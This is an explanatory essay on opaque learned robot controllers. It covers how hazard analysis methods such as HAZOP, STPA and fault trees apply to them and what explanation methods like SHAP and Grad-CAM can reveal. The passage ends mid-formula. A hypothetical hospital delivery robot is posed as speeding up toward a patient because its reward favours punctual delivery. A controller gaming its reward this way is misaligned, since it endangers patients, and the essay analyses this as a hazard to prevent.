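# Opaque learned robot controllers and whether explanations help hazard analysis

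## Learned robot controllers and how safety engineers analyse hazards

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions such as steering, braking or moving an arm. Learned controllers already operate driverless taxis, and research groups have built them for surgery, household work and drug dosing. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a controller behaves. Such a controller is called opaque because people cannot tell from its parameters why it acts as it does or what it will do in a new situation.

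Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and their consequences. Engineers begin it before a machine enters service and continue it during use. They developed its main techniques before today's learned controllers existed, for machines whose workings they could inspect. Researchers have since developed many kinds of explanation for neural networks, from heat maps over a camera image to written reasons for a manoeuvre. It is much less clear whether these explanations help engineers foresee how a robot could hurt someone or prevent the harm.

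### From written rules to trained controllers

In a programmed controller, an engineer writes a rule telling the robot to brake if an obstacle is within its stopping distance. A reviewer can find that rule in the code and check whether its threshold suits a wet road, but can't do the same for a learned controller because it has no such line of code.

For about two decades, most self-driving cars used a modular stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as a chain of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Some of these modules contain neural networks, but engineers can inspect what passes between them, such as a list of detected objects with their positions and speeds. If a car hits a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was on the list. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor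 data and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final action to adjust every layer. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

Training commonly has two stages. In imitation learning, developers record human drivers' actions and adjust the network's parameters until its actions are close to the humans' when given the same sensor readings. The resulting controller drives well in ordinary traffic but poorly in situations that are rare in the recordings. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes such as wide safety margins and smooth driving. Training then adjusts the network to increase the total reward it can expect. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit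 this stage with most of the gain in rare and dangerous situations, though they add that poorly designed rewards and unrealistic simulators limit it. Neither stage produces a description of what the controller will do. The reward function specifies what the developers wanted, which may differ from what the network learned.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes in images and text and puts out robot or vehicle actions, sometimes with written reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

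a = H(F(x | θ))

where x is the input (camera images, laser scans, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", the car's own speed), F is a vision-language model with parameters θ, and H is a smaller part that converts the model's internal state into an action a. The action may be a series of points for the car to pass through, a set of steering and pedal values, or text. In some designs the large model only advises, and a faster planner computes the path. Hu and colleagues regard VLAs as more interpretable than networks that map images straight to actions, because a VLA can give its reasons in words. Whether those words match what produced the action is a matter for experiment.

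The distinction between modular and end-to-end systems has become less clear in the cars now on the road. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that the robotaxi company Waymo, like Tesla, runs its commercial fleet on a model trained end to end. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, which a separate onboard layer uses to check each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that purely end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" and calls the checking layer non-negotiable. Waymo has a commercial interest in contrasting its system with purely end-to-end ones. It also describes the checking layer as AI-based, so the check does not rely only on hand-written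 rules.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026 in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over when it is safe to do so, but they cannot steer or brake. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that the British company Wayve launched its service within hours of Tesla's. Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put Wayve's software into its cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA offers developers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open vision-language-action (VLA) model with 34 billion parameters that produces a path and a written reasoning trace. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes how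 NVIDIA shrinks the model to about two billion parameters for use in a car and pairs it with a conventional stack, with an arbitration layer that picks between the two proposed paths.

Outside driving, many learned controllers are still research systems. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a VLA, π0.5, that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The same year a Johns Hopkins University team reported that its surgical robot SRT-H, trained by imitation, had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of gallbladders taken from pigs. A 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA* applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to work out when doctors should start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. That policy only gives advice, but it is as opaque to the doctor who follows it as a robotaxi's controller is to a passenger.

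### Hazard, risk and countermeasure

Harm is injury to people or damage to something they value. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car moving towards a cyclist it has not detected. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, finds that AI researchers often use these terms interchangeably and lose the distinctions between them. She also distinguishes safety from doing the job as specified. A self-driving car may reach the correct lane before a turn, as required, but force another driver to brake hard, so the safety requirement has to limit how the manoeuvre affects others.

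A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as glare, that sets off unsafe behaviour in a system that is otherwise working as built. Freeway roadworks may be an example. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

A countermeasure is a change to the design, the operating limits or the supervision that removes a hazard or lowers its risk. For automated vehicles, the operating limits are called the operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, times and road types the makers designed the system for. No such description is complete. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that even on a motorway, a car may meet a pedestrian or cyclist who has no legal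 right to be there.

### Four techniques of hazard analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a machine's individual parts. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the whole machine. They rank the failures, usually by severity, frequency and how easily someone would notice them in time. The method dates from military engineering in the 1940s, and it suits hardware that wears out or breaks at measurable rates.

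Fault tree analysis instead starts with one unwanted event, such as "robot strikes patient", and works down through its possible causes. The engineer joins causes with AND where all must occur together and with OR where any one is enough. If the robot strikes the patient only when its controller fails to brake (one approach in 1,000) and its bumper switch also fails (one in 100), the probability of a collision is one in 100,000 per approach. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which they would not be if a dirty lens covered both sensors.

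A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for deviations from what a system's designers intend to happen. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s. The team combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". Combining "flow" with "reverse", for example, gives a product running backwards through a pipe, and the team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the method to diagrams of how people and robots interact. One case is a robotic walker that helps frail patients to stand. Combining the precondition "the robot is in front of the patient" with "no" gives a situation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and falls. For this robot, the analyst examined 317 deviations in the conditions of use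 and 676 in the exchanges between patient and machine, and identified 16 hazards. Guiochet puts the effort at less than half a person-month per robot and does not claim that the method is complete, since no single technique finds every hazard.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps: define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them; draw the control structure, showing the commands and feedback between its parts; identify unsafe control actions; and work out the scenarios that could cause them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each unsafe control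 action must be listed with its context, because designers would not have included a command that was always unsafe. The analysis also covers the controller's process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, so the computer registers a landing and shuts off the thrusters in mid-air.

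### A worked example: a delivery robot approaches a patient

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines along a ward corridor at 1.2 metres per second. A learned controller sets its speed and direction. The controller was trained first on runs that staff steered by hand and then with a reward for punctual delivery. A patient with a walking frame comes out of a doorway. The design intention is that the robot slows when a person is near and stops at a safe distance. The following table shows five guidewords applied to "slows near a person", with all details invented for illustration.

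| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not slow | The controller has not registered the patient behind the frame | Collision and fall | A separate distance sensor that applies the brakes |
| Late | The robot slows only one metre away | Glare from a wet floor delays detection | The robot hits the frame | A lower speed limit on wards |
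| Less | The robot slows too little | Staff in the training runs stepped aside quickly | The patient hurries and loses balance | A speed cap that tightens with distance |
| Other than | The robot swerves instead of slowing | Staff in the training runs steered round people | The robot hits a second person | A ban on overtaking in narrow corridors |
| Reverse | The robot speeds up | The reward favours getting past before the patient blocks the way | Collision at higher speed | A changed reward, then new tests |

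The robot's stopping distance supports the speed limit. A robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate b travels vt + v²/2b before it stops. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at one metre per second squared, it needs 1.32 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, so it hits a patient it detects one metre away. From 0.6 metres per second, it needs 0.48 metres and stops in time.

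STPA begins with the loss, here injury to a person on the ward. Two hazards lead to it: the robot comes closer to a person than the minimum distance (H-1), or it exerts a sudden force on someone who is touching it (H-2). Turning H-1 round gives a safety constraint, that the robot must keep the minimum distance. In the control structure a nurse can dispatch or pause the robot, the learned controller commands the motors and brakes, and cameras and wheel sensors send feedback. The brake command can then be unsafe in each of the four ways:

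- The controller does not brake while a patient is stepping into its path (H-1).
- It brakes sharply while a patient is leaning on the robot for support (H-2).
- It brakes after the gap has shrunk below the stopping distance (H-1).
- It releases the brakes while the patient is still crossing (H-1).

In one scenario for the early release, the patient pauses right in front of the robot, below the camera's view, and the controller responds as if the corridor were empty. In another, the nurse's screen shows "waiting" and she assumes that the robot will stay put until she sends it on. The first scenario calls for a short-range sensor near the floor and a rule that the robot stays still until the sensor has shown a clear path for several seconds, and the second calls for a different message on the screen. Neither scenario was in the HAZOP table, although a team that applied "early" to the robot's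 restart would probably have found the first.

The causes are the least certain entries in this analysis. An engineer could check each one against the code of a programmed controller, but for a learned controller they remain conjectures until a test or explanation supports them. The separate sensor and the speed limit work whatever the reason for the late braking, so this uncertainty hardly matters for them. It matters a good deal for the changed reward, because if the robot speeds up for some other reason, retraining will not fix the fault and the developers may believe that it has.

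### Who needs the explanation, and for what

People want explanations of a robot's behaviour for different purposes. A passenger may want to know why the car has stopped, and whether to worry. A safety driver, who sits in a test vehicle ready to take over, has a second or two to judge whether the system has misread the road. A clinician has to accept or reject one recommendation for one patient. An accident investigator has months to work out what caused a single event, but only the data that the machine recorded. The safety engineer has the more general problem of working out which situations, including ones nobody has yet seen, will set off unsafe behaviour, and what change would prevent it. An explanation such as "slowing for a pedestrian" may satisfy the passenger without giving the engineer a cause to record in the hazard analysis. The engineer's problem is the main concern here, and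 evidence about the other groups matters chiefly where it bears on that problem.

Whether an explanation has helped depends on two outcomes, better hazard prediction and better countermeasures. Prediction improves when engineers who have the explanation find real hazards they would otherwise miss, or say more accurately where the controller will fail, without listing so many false hazards that the real ones are overlooked. Countermeasures improve when they reduce harm more than those the same engineers would have chosen without the explanation. An explanation can improve prediction without improving countermeasures. For example, the hospital's engineers might learn that glare hides walking frames from the controller, but still only impose the speed limit they had already planned.

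## Why an opaque controller makes hazard analysis harder

FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all depend on facts that engineers normally take from a machine's design. Engineers need to know what each function should do, which part performs it, how that part can fail, how the failure leads to harm and how often. After making a change, they need to know that it removed the hazard without creating another. A learned controller leaves gaps in each of these areas of knowledge, although opacity does not cause all of them.

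### What each step needs

A HAZOP cannot begin until someone has stated the design intention. For a car's brakes it might be "stop for pedestrians". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, shows how hard that phrase is to define precisely. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but gives a programmer no test to apply to an image. Developers therefore rely on examples, and the white paper concludes that the training data become part of the specification. The data can also introduce unwanted behaviour, and the analyst then has no separate statement of intent to compare it with.

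People watching a car can recognise most bad manoeuvres, but they may not recognise bad drug dosing. If the vasopressin policy's advice differs from normal practice, the difference could be dangerous, or it could be the improvement the researchers hoped for.

FMEA and fault trees need components with known functions. Reinforcement learning produces a single mapping from observations to actions, which engineers cannot verify module by module, as Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA*. The network has layers, but no designer gave each layer a function that an analyst could check. The size of this problem depends on the architecture. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes an STPA method for driving systems trained end to end that keep sub-modules with explicit interfaces. It does not cover systems that put everything into one model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of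 Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides the safety argument for an end-to-end car into requirements, testing and post-deployment phases. This organises the evidence, but an engineer still can't tell which part of the network to suspect. A dosing policy is a little easier to analyse than a driving network, because its inputs are usually named measurements such as blood pressure rather than pixels.

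An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail, such as sticking open, sticking shut or leaking, and analyse each one. No such list exists for a controller whose output depends on a whole camera image, and a self-driving car may drive at a cyclist even when every part is working. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, argues that classical machine-safety standards assume that engineers can enumerate faults, specify behaviour fully at design time and validate a machine once. He thinks none of this holds for learned systems at scale. In health care there are fewer inputs, but the dangerous cases may be combinations of them, and a patient record with 300 variables contains 44,850 pairs.

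Once engineers have found an unsafe action, they need to know the causal path from condition to harm so that a countermeasure can interrupt it. Tests may show that a controller fails more often in glare without showing whether the cause is the glare or the long shadows that come with a low sun. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures but gives little causal understanding of the network. In driving, engineers can replay a scene in a simulator with one element removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly defines a "necessary" explanation as a set of elements in a failed run whose removal avoids the failure. Standards have begun to mention such evidence. Priyadershi (2026) notes in *Output Type Before Quality* that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, lists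 counterfactual analysis as a technique. In medicine, however, nobody can replay a patient's case with one element removed. Doctors tend to treat the sickest people first, so hospital records can make early treatment look harmful when the illness did the damage.

Next comes probability. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail from the history of similar bearings. For a learned controller, the equivalent calculation is

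P(unsafe action) = Σ P(c) × P(unsafe action | c)

where the conditions c do not overlap and together cover everything the robot may meet. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 passes an unusual work zone, and that the controller fails there one time in ten. This adds one unsafe trip in 100,000, but only if someone has put the work zone on the list. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for the missing figures. According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), current large models for robots do not reliably account for two sources of uncertainty, noise in the surroundings and gaps in what the model has learned. Car companies can also count crashes over millions of miles. In intensive care, many patients die under the best available treatment, so it takes a controlled comparison to tell whether a policy has added to the deaths.

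Finally, engineers must show that a fix worked and broke nothing else. In hand-written code, a reviewer can trace which functions use a changed rule. Retraining may alter every parameter, so a network that now copes with glare may have become worse in rain, and engineers cannot see this by inspecting the parameters. They can rerun their tests, but these cover only the conditions they thought of. A driving team can run thousands of simulated scenes after each change, while a hospital can rerun old records, which do not show what would have happened if doctors had followed different advice.

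### Attempts to adapt the methods

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) introduced HILLS, an extension of HAZOP to systems with learned parts. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks in it, using a neural network to detect objects in camera images. They analyse it on three levels, starting with the whole system. There they apply the guideword "no" to the data flowing from camera to network. Without that data the vehicle follows an erratic path, and one countermeasure is a second guidance system that uses sound. The next level is the development process, where "less" means too little data. With new guidewords such as "wrong" and "perturbed", the team also considers mislabelled images and datasets that an attacker has contaminated. The innermost level is the network, which they divide into blocks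 that extract features and detect objects.

HILLS is most convincing on the development process, because a team can say what people meant to do when they collected and labelled the data. It is much less useful for analysing the network itself. In one entry, Qi and colleagues pair wrong feature extraction with a badly chosen training setting and recommend explainable AI to locate the fault. This entry would fit almost any network, and they do not test whether an explanation would locate the fault. They connect the levels by matching guidewords, which they admit works only when the analysts choose the same words. The probabilities in their causal diagram are illustrative. For lack of space, they also left out the vehicle's motion planning, which used deep reinforcement learning and was the part of the vehicle most like a learned controller.

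A group in Stuttgart took a different approach, which was to recalculate the risk from whatever the controller is doing. Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, describe this dynamic risk assessment for a robot arm that learns to move a test tube from one place to another. Software logs the position and speed of each joint in simulation, and a neural network labels each stretch of movement as a skill: move, pick, carry or place. A program then builds a fault tree for each skill from the components in use, with failure probabilities from experts, and links the skills in sequence. In the simplest case, if skill i fails with probability pᵢ, the task succeeds with probability

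(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If each skill fails once in 1,000 attempts, the arm completes about 996 tasks in 1,000. The estimate changes when retraining makes the arm move faster or use a joint for longer. But the method mainly addresses hardware failure, so no fault tree includes the arm swinging the tube into a technician's face while all the motors work. The labelling network is also opaque, and Grimmeisen and colleagues present a design without results.

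*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), funded by the UK Health and Safety Executive, adapts four established methods to a factory vehicle in which a black-box AI makes every steering and speed decision. Chambers adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to HAZOP and finds, for instance, that the vehicle might treat a shiny floor as open space. His version of FMEA multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Misreading the surroundings scores 9, 5 and 7, which gives 315, the highest result among his examples. The frequency score is a judgement because nobody can derive it from the controller.

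Chambers also uses layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. He assumes a navigation error once in ten years. The vehicle's anomaly detector, a remote operator and an emergency stop button each fail one time in ten, and a separate laser-based system fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of a collision per year is then

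0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The target is 0.00001, so the design appears to have a tenfold margin. But Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if developers trained both on similar data. If the detector always fails when the main AI does, its factor becomes 1 and the margin is gone. If the laser-based system also shared the weakness, collisions would be 100 times more frequent than the target allows. He concludes that engineers cannot assume that safeguards fail independently, but he offers no way to measure how often two learned systems fail together. His assessment also excludes hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software.

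STPA is difficult to apply at its second step, because a single network has no internal control structure to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into phases and test the controller in each one. Their simulated delivery drone got past a tree on every run in still air, 95% of runs in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. They conclude that the drone is safe in wind up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training.

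Such an operating limit is useful, and finding it required no explanation of the network. But the evidence for this one is thin. If the 95% stands for 19 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the analysis defines as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues then retrained the drone with wind and a penalty for passing too close, but they do not report whether it did better.

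Negri applies STPA to a warehouse robot that carries goods at up to two metres per second among human workers. Only its perception is learned. The path planner and motion controller are separate parts with known functions, so he can draw the control structure in the usual way. He lists nine unsafe control actions and traces them to causes such as workers in yellow vests who do not match the training data, or radio interference that blocks a stop command. In another scenario, 50 robots share a zone meant for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed then travels 36 centimetres during the delay, instead of about four. Negri's main countermeasure is a supervisor program that slows the robot in stages when sensor data look unfamiliar or a sensor deteriorates.

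Negri treats the perception network itself as a single component in his analysis. He can say that it may give a wrong answer with high confidence, but not which inputs would cause this. He requires it to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, which would still permit 1,000 misses. When he presented the design in March 2026, the pilot with ten robots had not yet taken place.

### Whether opacity is the real obstacle

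Several of these problems would remain even if engineers could read every network. "Pedestrian" would be no easier to define, and two readable models could still fail together because they learned from the same data. Negri found most of his scenarios without looking inside the network.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue for analysing the whole system on the assumption that the model is unreliable. Engineers then design controls outside the model, such as input checks, monitoring and human oversight. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails, for which a language model helped them list 1,159 hazards and merge these into 50. For robots, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes surrounding a learned sensor with guards that keep the machine within permitted limits. The guards contain no machine learning,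 because engineers might be unable to verify them if they did. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits the controller into two modules. A large module condenses images and instructions into a short summary, and a small module combines the summary with distance readings to choose the action. The small module is meant to be simple enough to verify formally, which is infeasible with current tools for an end-to-end policy built on a large model.

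Such guards protect only against dangers that someone has defined in terms of things the guard can measure. A laser scanner can detect that a wall is one metre away, but not that the cones ahead mark a closed lane or that a police officer is waving traffic back. The guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse but may be disastrous on a level crossing. In health care, a dose limit prevents an overdose, but a patient can also die because the drug came too late.

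Statistical testing can measure dangers that no guard covers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own figures, which show 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) reports that these figures cover 271 million miles and that the difference is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the figures depend on the method of comparison. None of these results required an explanation of how the network works, and they are probably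 better evidence than any such explanation for deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road.

Crash rates are less useful for foreseeing a particular hazard, because they average over past roads and past software, and a good average can coexist with a serious weakness in one situation. California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had driven into work zones, about two months after the company published its figures. Measuring the rate of a rare harm also requires a very large sample. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% only when rn is greater than about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death and, strictly, start again after each retraining.

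### The comparison with medicines

Medicine already relies on treatments and judgements that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, researchers still do not fully understand general anaesthetics, and clinicians can't fully explain their own judgements. To decide whether a treatment works, doctors rely on controlled trials, because a plausible explanation can be wrong. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, for example, seemed certain to help heart attack survivors until a trial found that some of them increased deaths. By this argument, good trial results are enough to justify using an opaque controller, and insisting on an explanation could keep a safer machine out of use.

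The comparison with drugs works best for a controller that developers no longer retrain and that only advises doctors, because researchers can randomly assign patients to receive its advice or not. It is weaker for a fleet of robots, because developers keep retraining the controller and its surroundings change, whereas a drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy. The robots in a fleet also share one controller, so a single triggering condition can make them all fail on the same day. Before testing a drug in patients, pharmacologists use its chemistry and its effects in animals to predict which harms to look for. Hazard analysis similarly predicts harms from robots, and even partial knowledge of the controller's mechanism can help, although the trial carries more weight in the final decision.

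### Using only interpretable models

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for critical decisions. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued for this in 2019. An engineer can follow how an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, gets from input to output. An explanation added to an opaque model only approximates that model and may be wrong in the unusual case that matters for safety.

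McDermid and colleagues reply that interpretable models are less powerful than many alternatives and might do the job less well. If an interpretable controller overlooks more cyclists, it is not safer just because engineers can see why. The researchers also doubt that drivers would benefit from explanations while a car is moving, and they think a more powerful model may be justified if investigators can still apply explanation methods after an incident.

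The choice between a readable model and a neural network probably depends on the data. With a dozen clinical measurements, a readable model may perform almost as well as a neural network, and whoever prefers the network should have to show what it adds. For driving from camera images, a small decision tree is not a realistic alternative. Even a model with a simple form can become unreadable if it has enough inputs, as a case from Dutch local government shows.

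### Which hazards explanations could have mitigated in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to select welfare recipients for fraud checks. The model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a study from Delft University of Technology, applied a form of STPA to the model and the offices around it. Working from public documents, they identified five scenarios:

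- The model learned from poor or biased data.
- Staff could not interpret its scores well enough to overrule them.
- The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them.
- Recipients complained late or not at all, partly because they depended on the benefits.
- The model kept selecting people whom investigators had already cleared.

Buszydlik and colleagues then considered which hazards explanations could reasonably mitigate, assuming the explanations were faithful and meaningful. They found two, which, judging from their discussion, are the interpretation of scores and the handling of complaints. Even these would have been difficult to mitigate in practice. One method they tried for generating counterfactual explanations produced some that changed as many as 70 features of a person's record. The other hazards needed administrative remedies, such as better data collection or a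 limit on repeat investigations, and an interpretable model would not have removed them either. The model they studied had 315 features, which form 49,455 pairs to check for bias, and Buszydlik and colleagues consider even a simple logistic regression of that size inscrutable.

Engineers cannot assume that the success rate of two out of five would hold for robots. The count depends on how the analysts divided up the hazards, and the researchers say that their findings are specific to the context. Most of the Rotterdam hazards arose in offices and procedures, whereas a robot can injure someone through its controller's actions alone, so an explanation of the controller has more to address. The study also assessed explanations as countermeasures and did not test whether they help analysts discover hazards. The Rotterdam case does offer some evidence that openness helps with discovery. Journalists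 exposed the model's bias against vulnerable groups after the city had shared its code, and they later published the model file and training data.

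## What each explanation method computes and what it leaves out

The Rotterdam analysts assumed that explanations would be faithful and meaningful. Even if they are, what an explanation can add to a hazard analysis depends on what the method computes. Most methods take a trained controller and one or more of its inputs and produce something a person can read, such as a set of scores, an altered scene, a small decision tree or a sentence.

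*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 papers, groups explanations by how much of the controller's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, for example "it braked in this frame because of the cyclist on the left". A cohort explanation covers a group of similar decisions. A global explanation covers the whole controller, for example "it brakes for any cyclist within 20 metres".

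Hazard analysis mainly concerns conditions that nobody has tested. A local explanation of a decision made at noon does not show what the controller will do at dusk. A global explanation covers more, but researchers build it from the inputs they have, so they still have to test whether it holds in other conditions.

### Shapley values

An attribution scores how much each input (a feature or image region) contributed to one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the controller's output is the payment. The score of input i is

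φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to the set. The first is a weight that makes the total an average over all the orders in which one could add the inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores meet three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

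These conditions do not make the scores suitable for hazard analysis. Suppose one controller brakes only if an obstacle is both near and visible, and another brakes if an obstacle is near, visible, or both. In the table, 1 means braking and 0 means no braking.

| What holds | AND controller | OR controller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Near only | 0 | 1 |
| Visible only | 0 | 1 |
| Near and visible | 1 | 1 |

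With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. When the obstacle is near and visible, the score for visibility is

AND: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The same calculation gives nearness a score of 0.5 in both controllers. The explanations are identical, but if fog hides the nearby obstacle, the AND controller keeps driving while the OR controller still brakes. In an FMEA, an engineer would have to record the effect of loss of visibility as "no braking" for the AND controller and "no effect" for the OR controller, and the scores don't show which entry is correct for which controller.

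*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a factor's sufficiency, the probability of the outcome when the factor is present, from its necessity, the probability that the factor is present when the outcome occurs. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, visibility has a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1 in the AND controller, and a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3 in the OR controller. A Shapley value is the average amount by which an input raises the sufficiency of a random set of other inputs, so it can't show which inputs the controller could do without. The paper's method instead lists the smallest sets of inputs that are enough for the outcome, which are "near and visible" together for the AND controller and either one alone for the OR controller. An engineer could turn these sets into fault-tree gates,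 although finding them becomes slow when there are many inputs.

An interaction score also distinguishes the two controllers. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls an interaction positive when two inputs are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and negative when they are worth less. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the AND controller and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the OR controller. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and larger groups of inputs may interact too.

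The result of 0.5 depends on comparing the decision with one where neither condition holds. SHAP instead fills in the absent inputs by averaging over data. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, SHAP gives each input 0.375 in the AND controller and 0.125 in the OR controller. But most driving data are uneventful, and if each condition holds only 1% of the time, the scores are almost the same, at 0.50 for AND and 0.49 for OR.

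*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a more basic weakness. For every number of inputs from four up, there are yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant input has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The proof uses specially constructed functions, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Gradient heatmaps

The number of possible sets S doubles with each added input, which rules out an exact Shapley calculation for every pixel of an image. Gradient heatmaps are much cheaper. A gradient measures how much the output changes for a very small change in one input, and a computer can work it out for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. For an action a and the image value I at pixel (u, v), the heatmap is

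|∂a/∂I(u, v)|

*See like a Robot* (2026) applies this method to a robot that uses both a colour image and a map of 3D coordinates. The heatmap showed that the gripper's planned motion was most sensitive to the coordinates of the object it was reaching for. Hiding the coordinates of the object and the robot reduced success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%, which confirms that the robot used them. But the robot still succeeded about four-fifths as often as before, probably because it could also find the object in the colour image. An engineer could not have predicted from the heatmap how well the robot would perform without those coordinates.

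Gradients also vanish where the output has levelled off. If a car is already braking as hard as it can for a child in the road, the gradient may be close to zero at every pixel, including those that show the child.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined gradients with the network's internal activity. The last image layer of a convolutional network contains many small maps, A¹, A² and so on, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates a weight for each map from the gradient of the chosen output y, then adds up the weighted maps:

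αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

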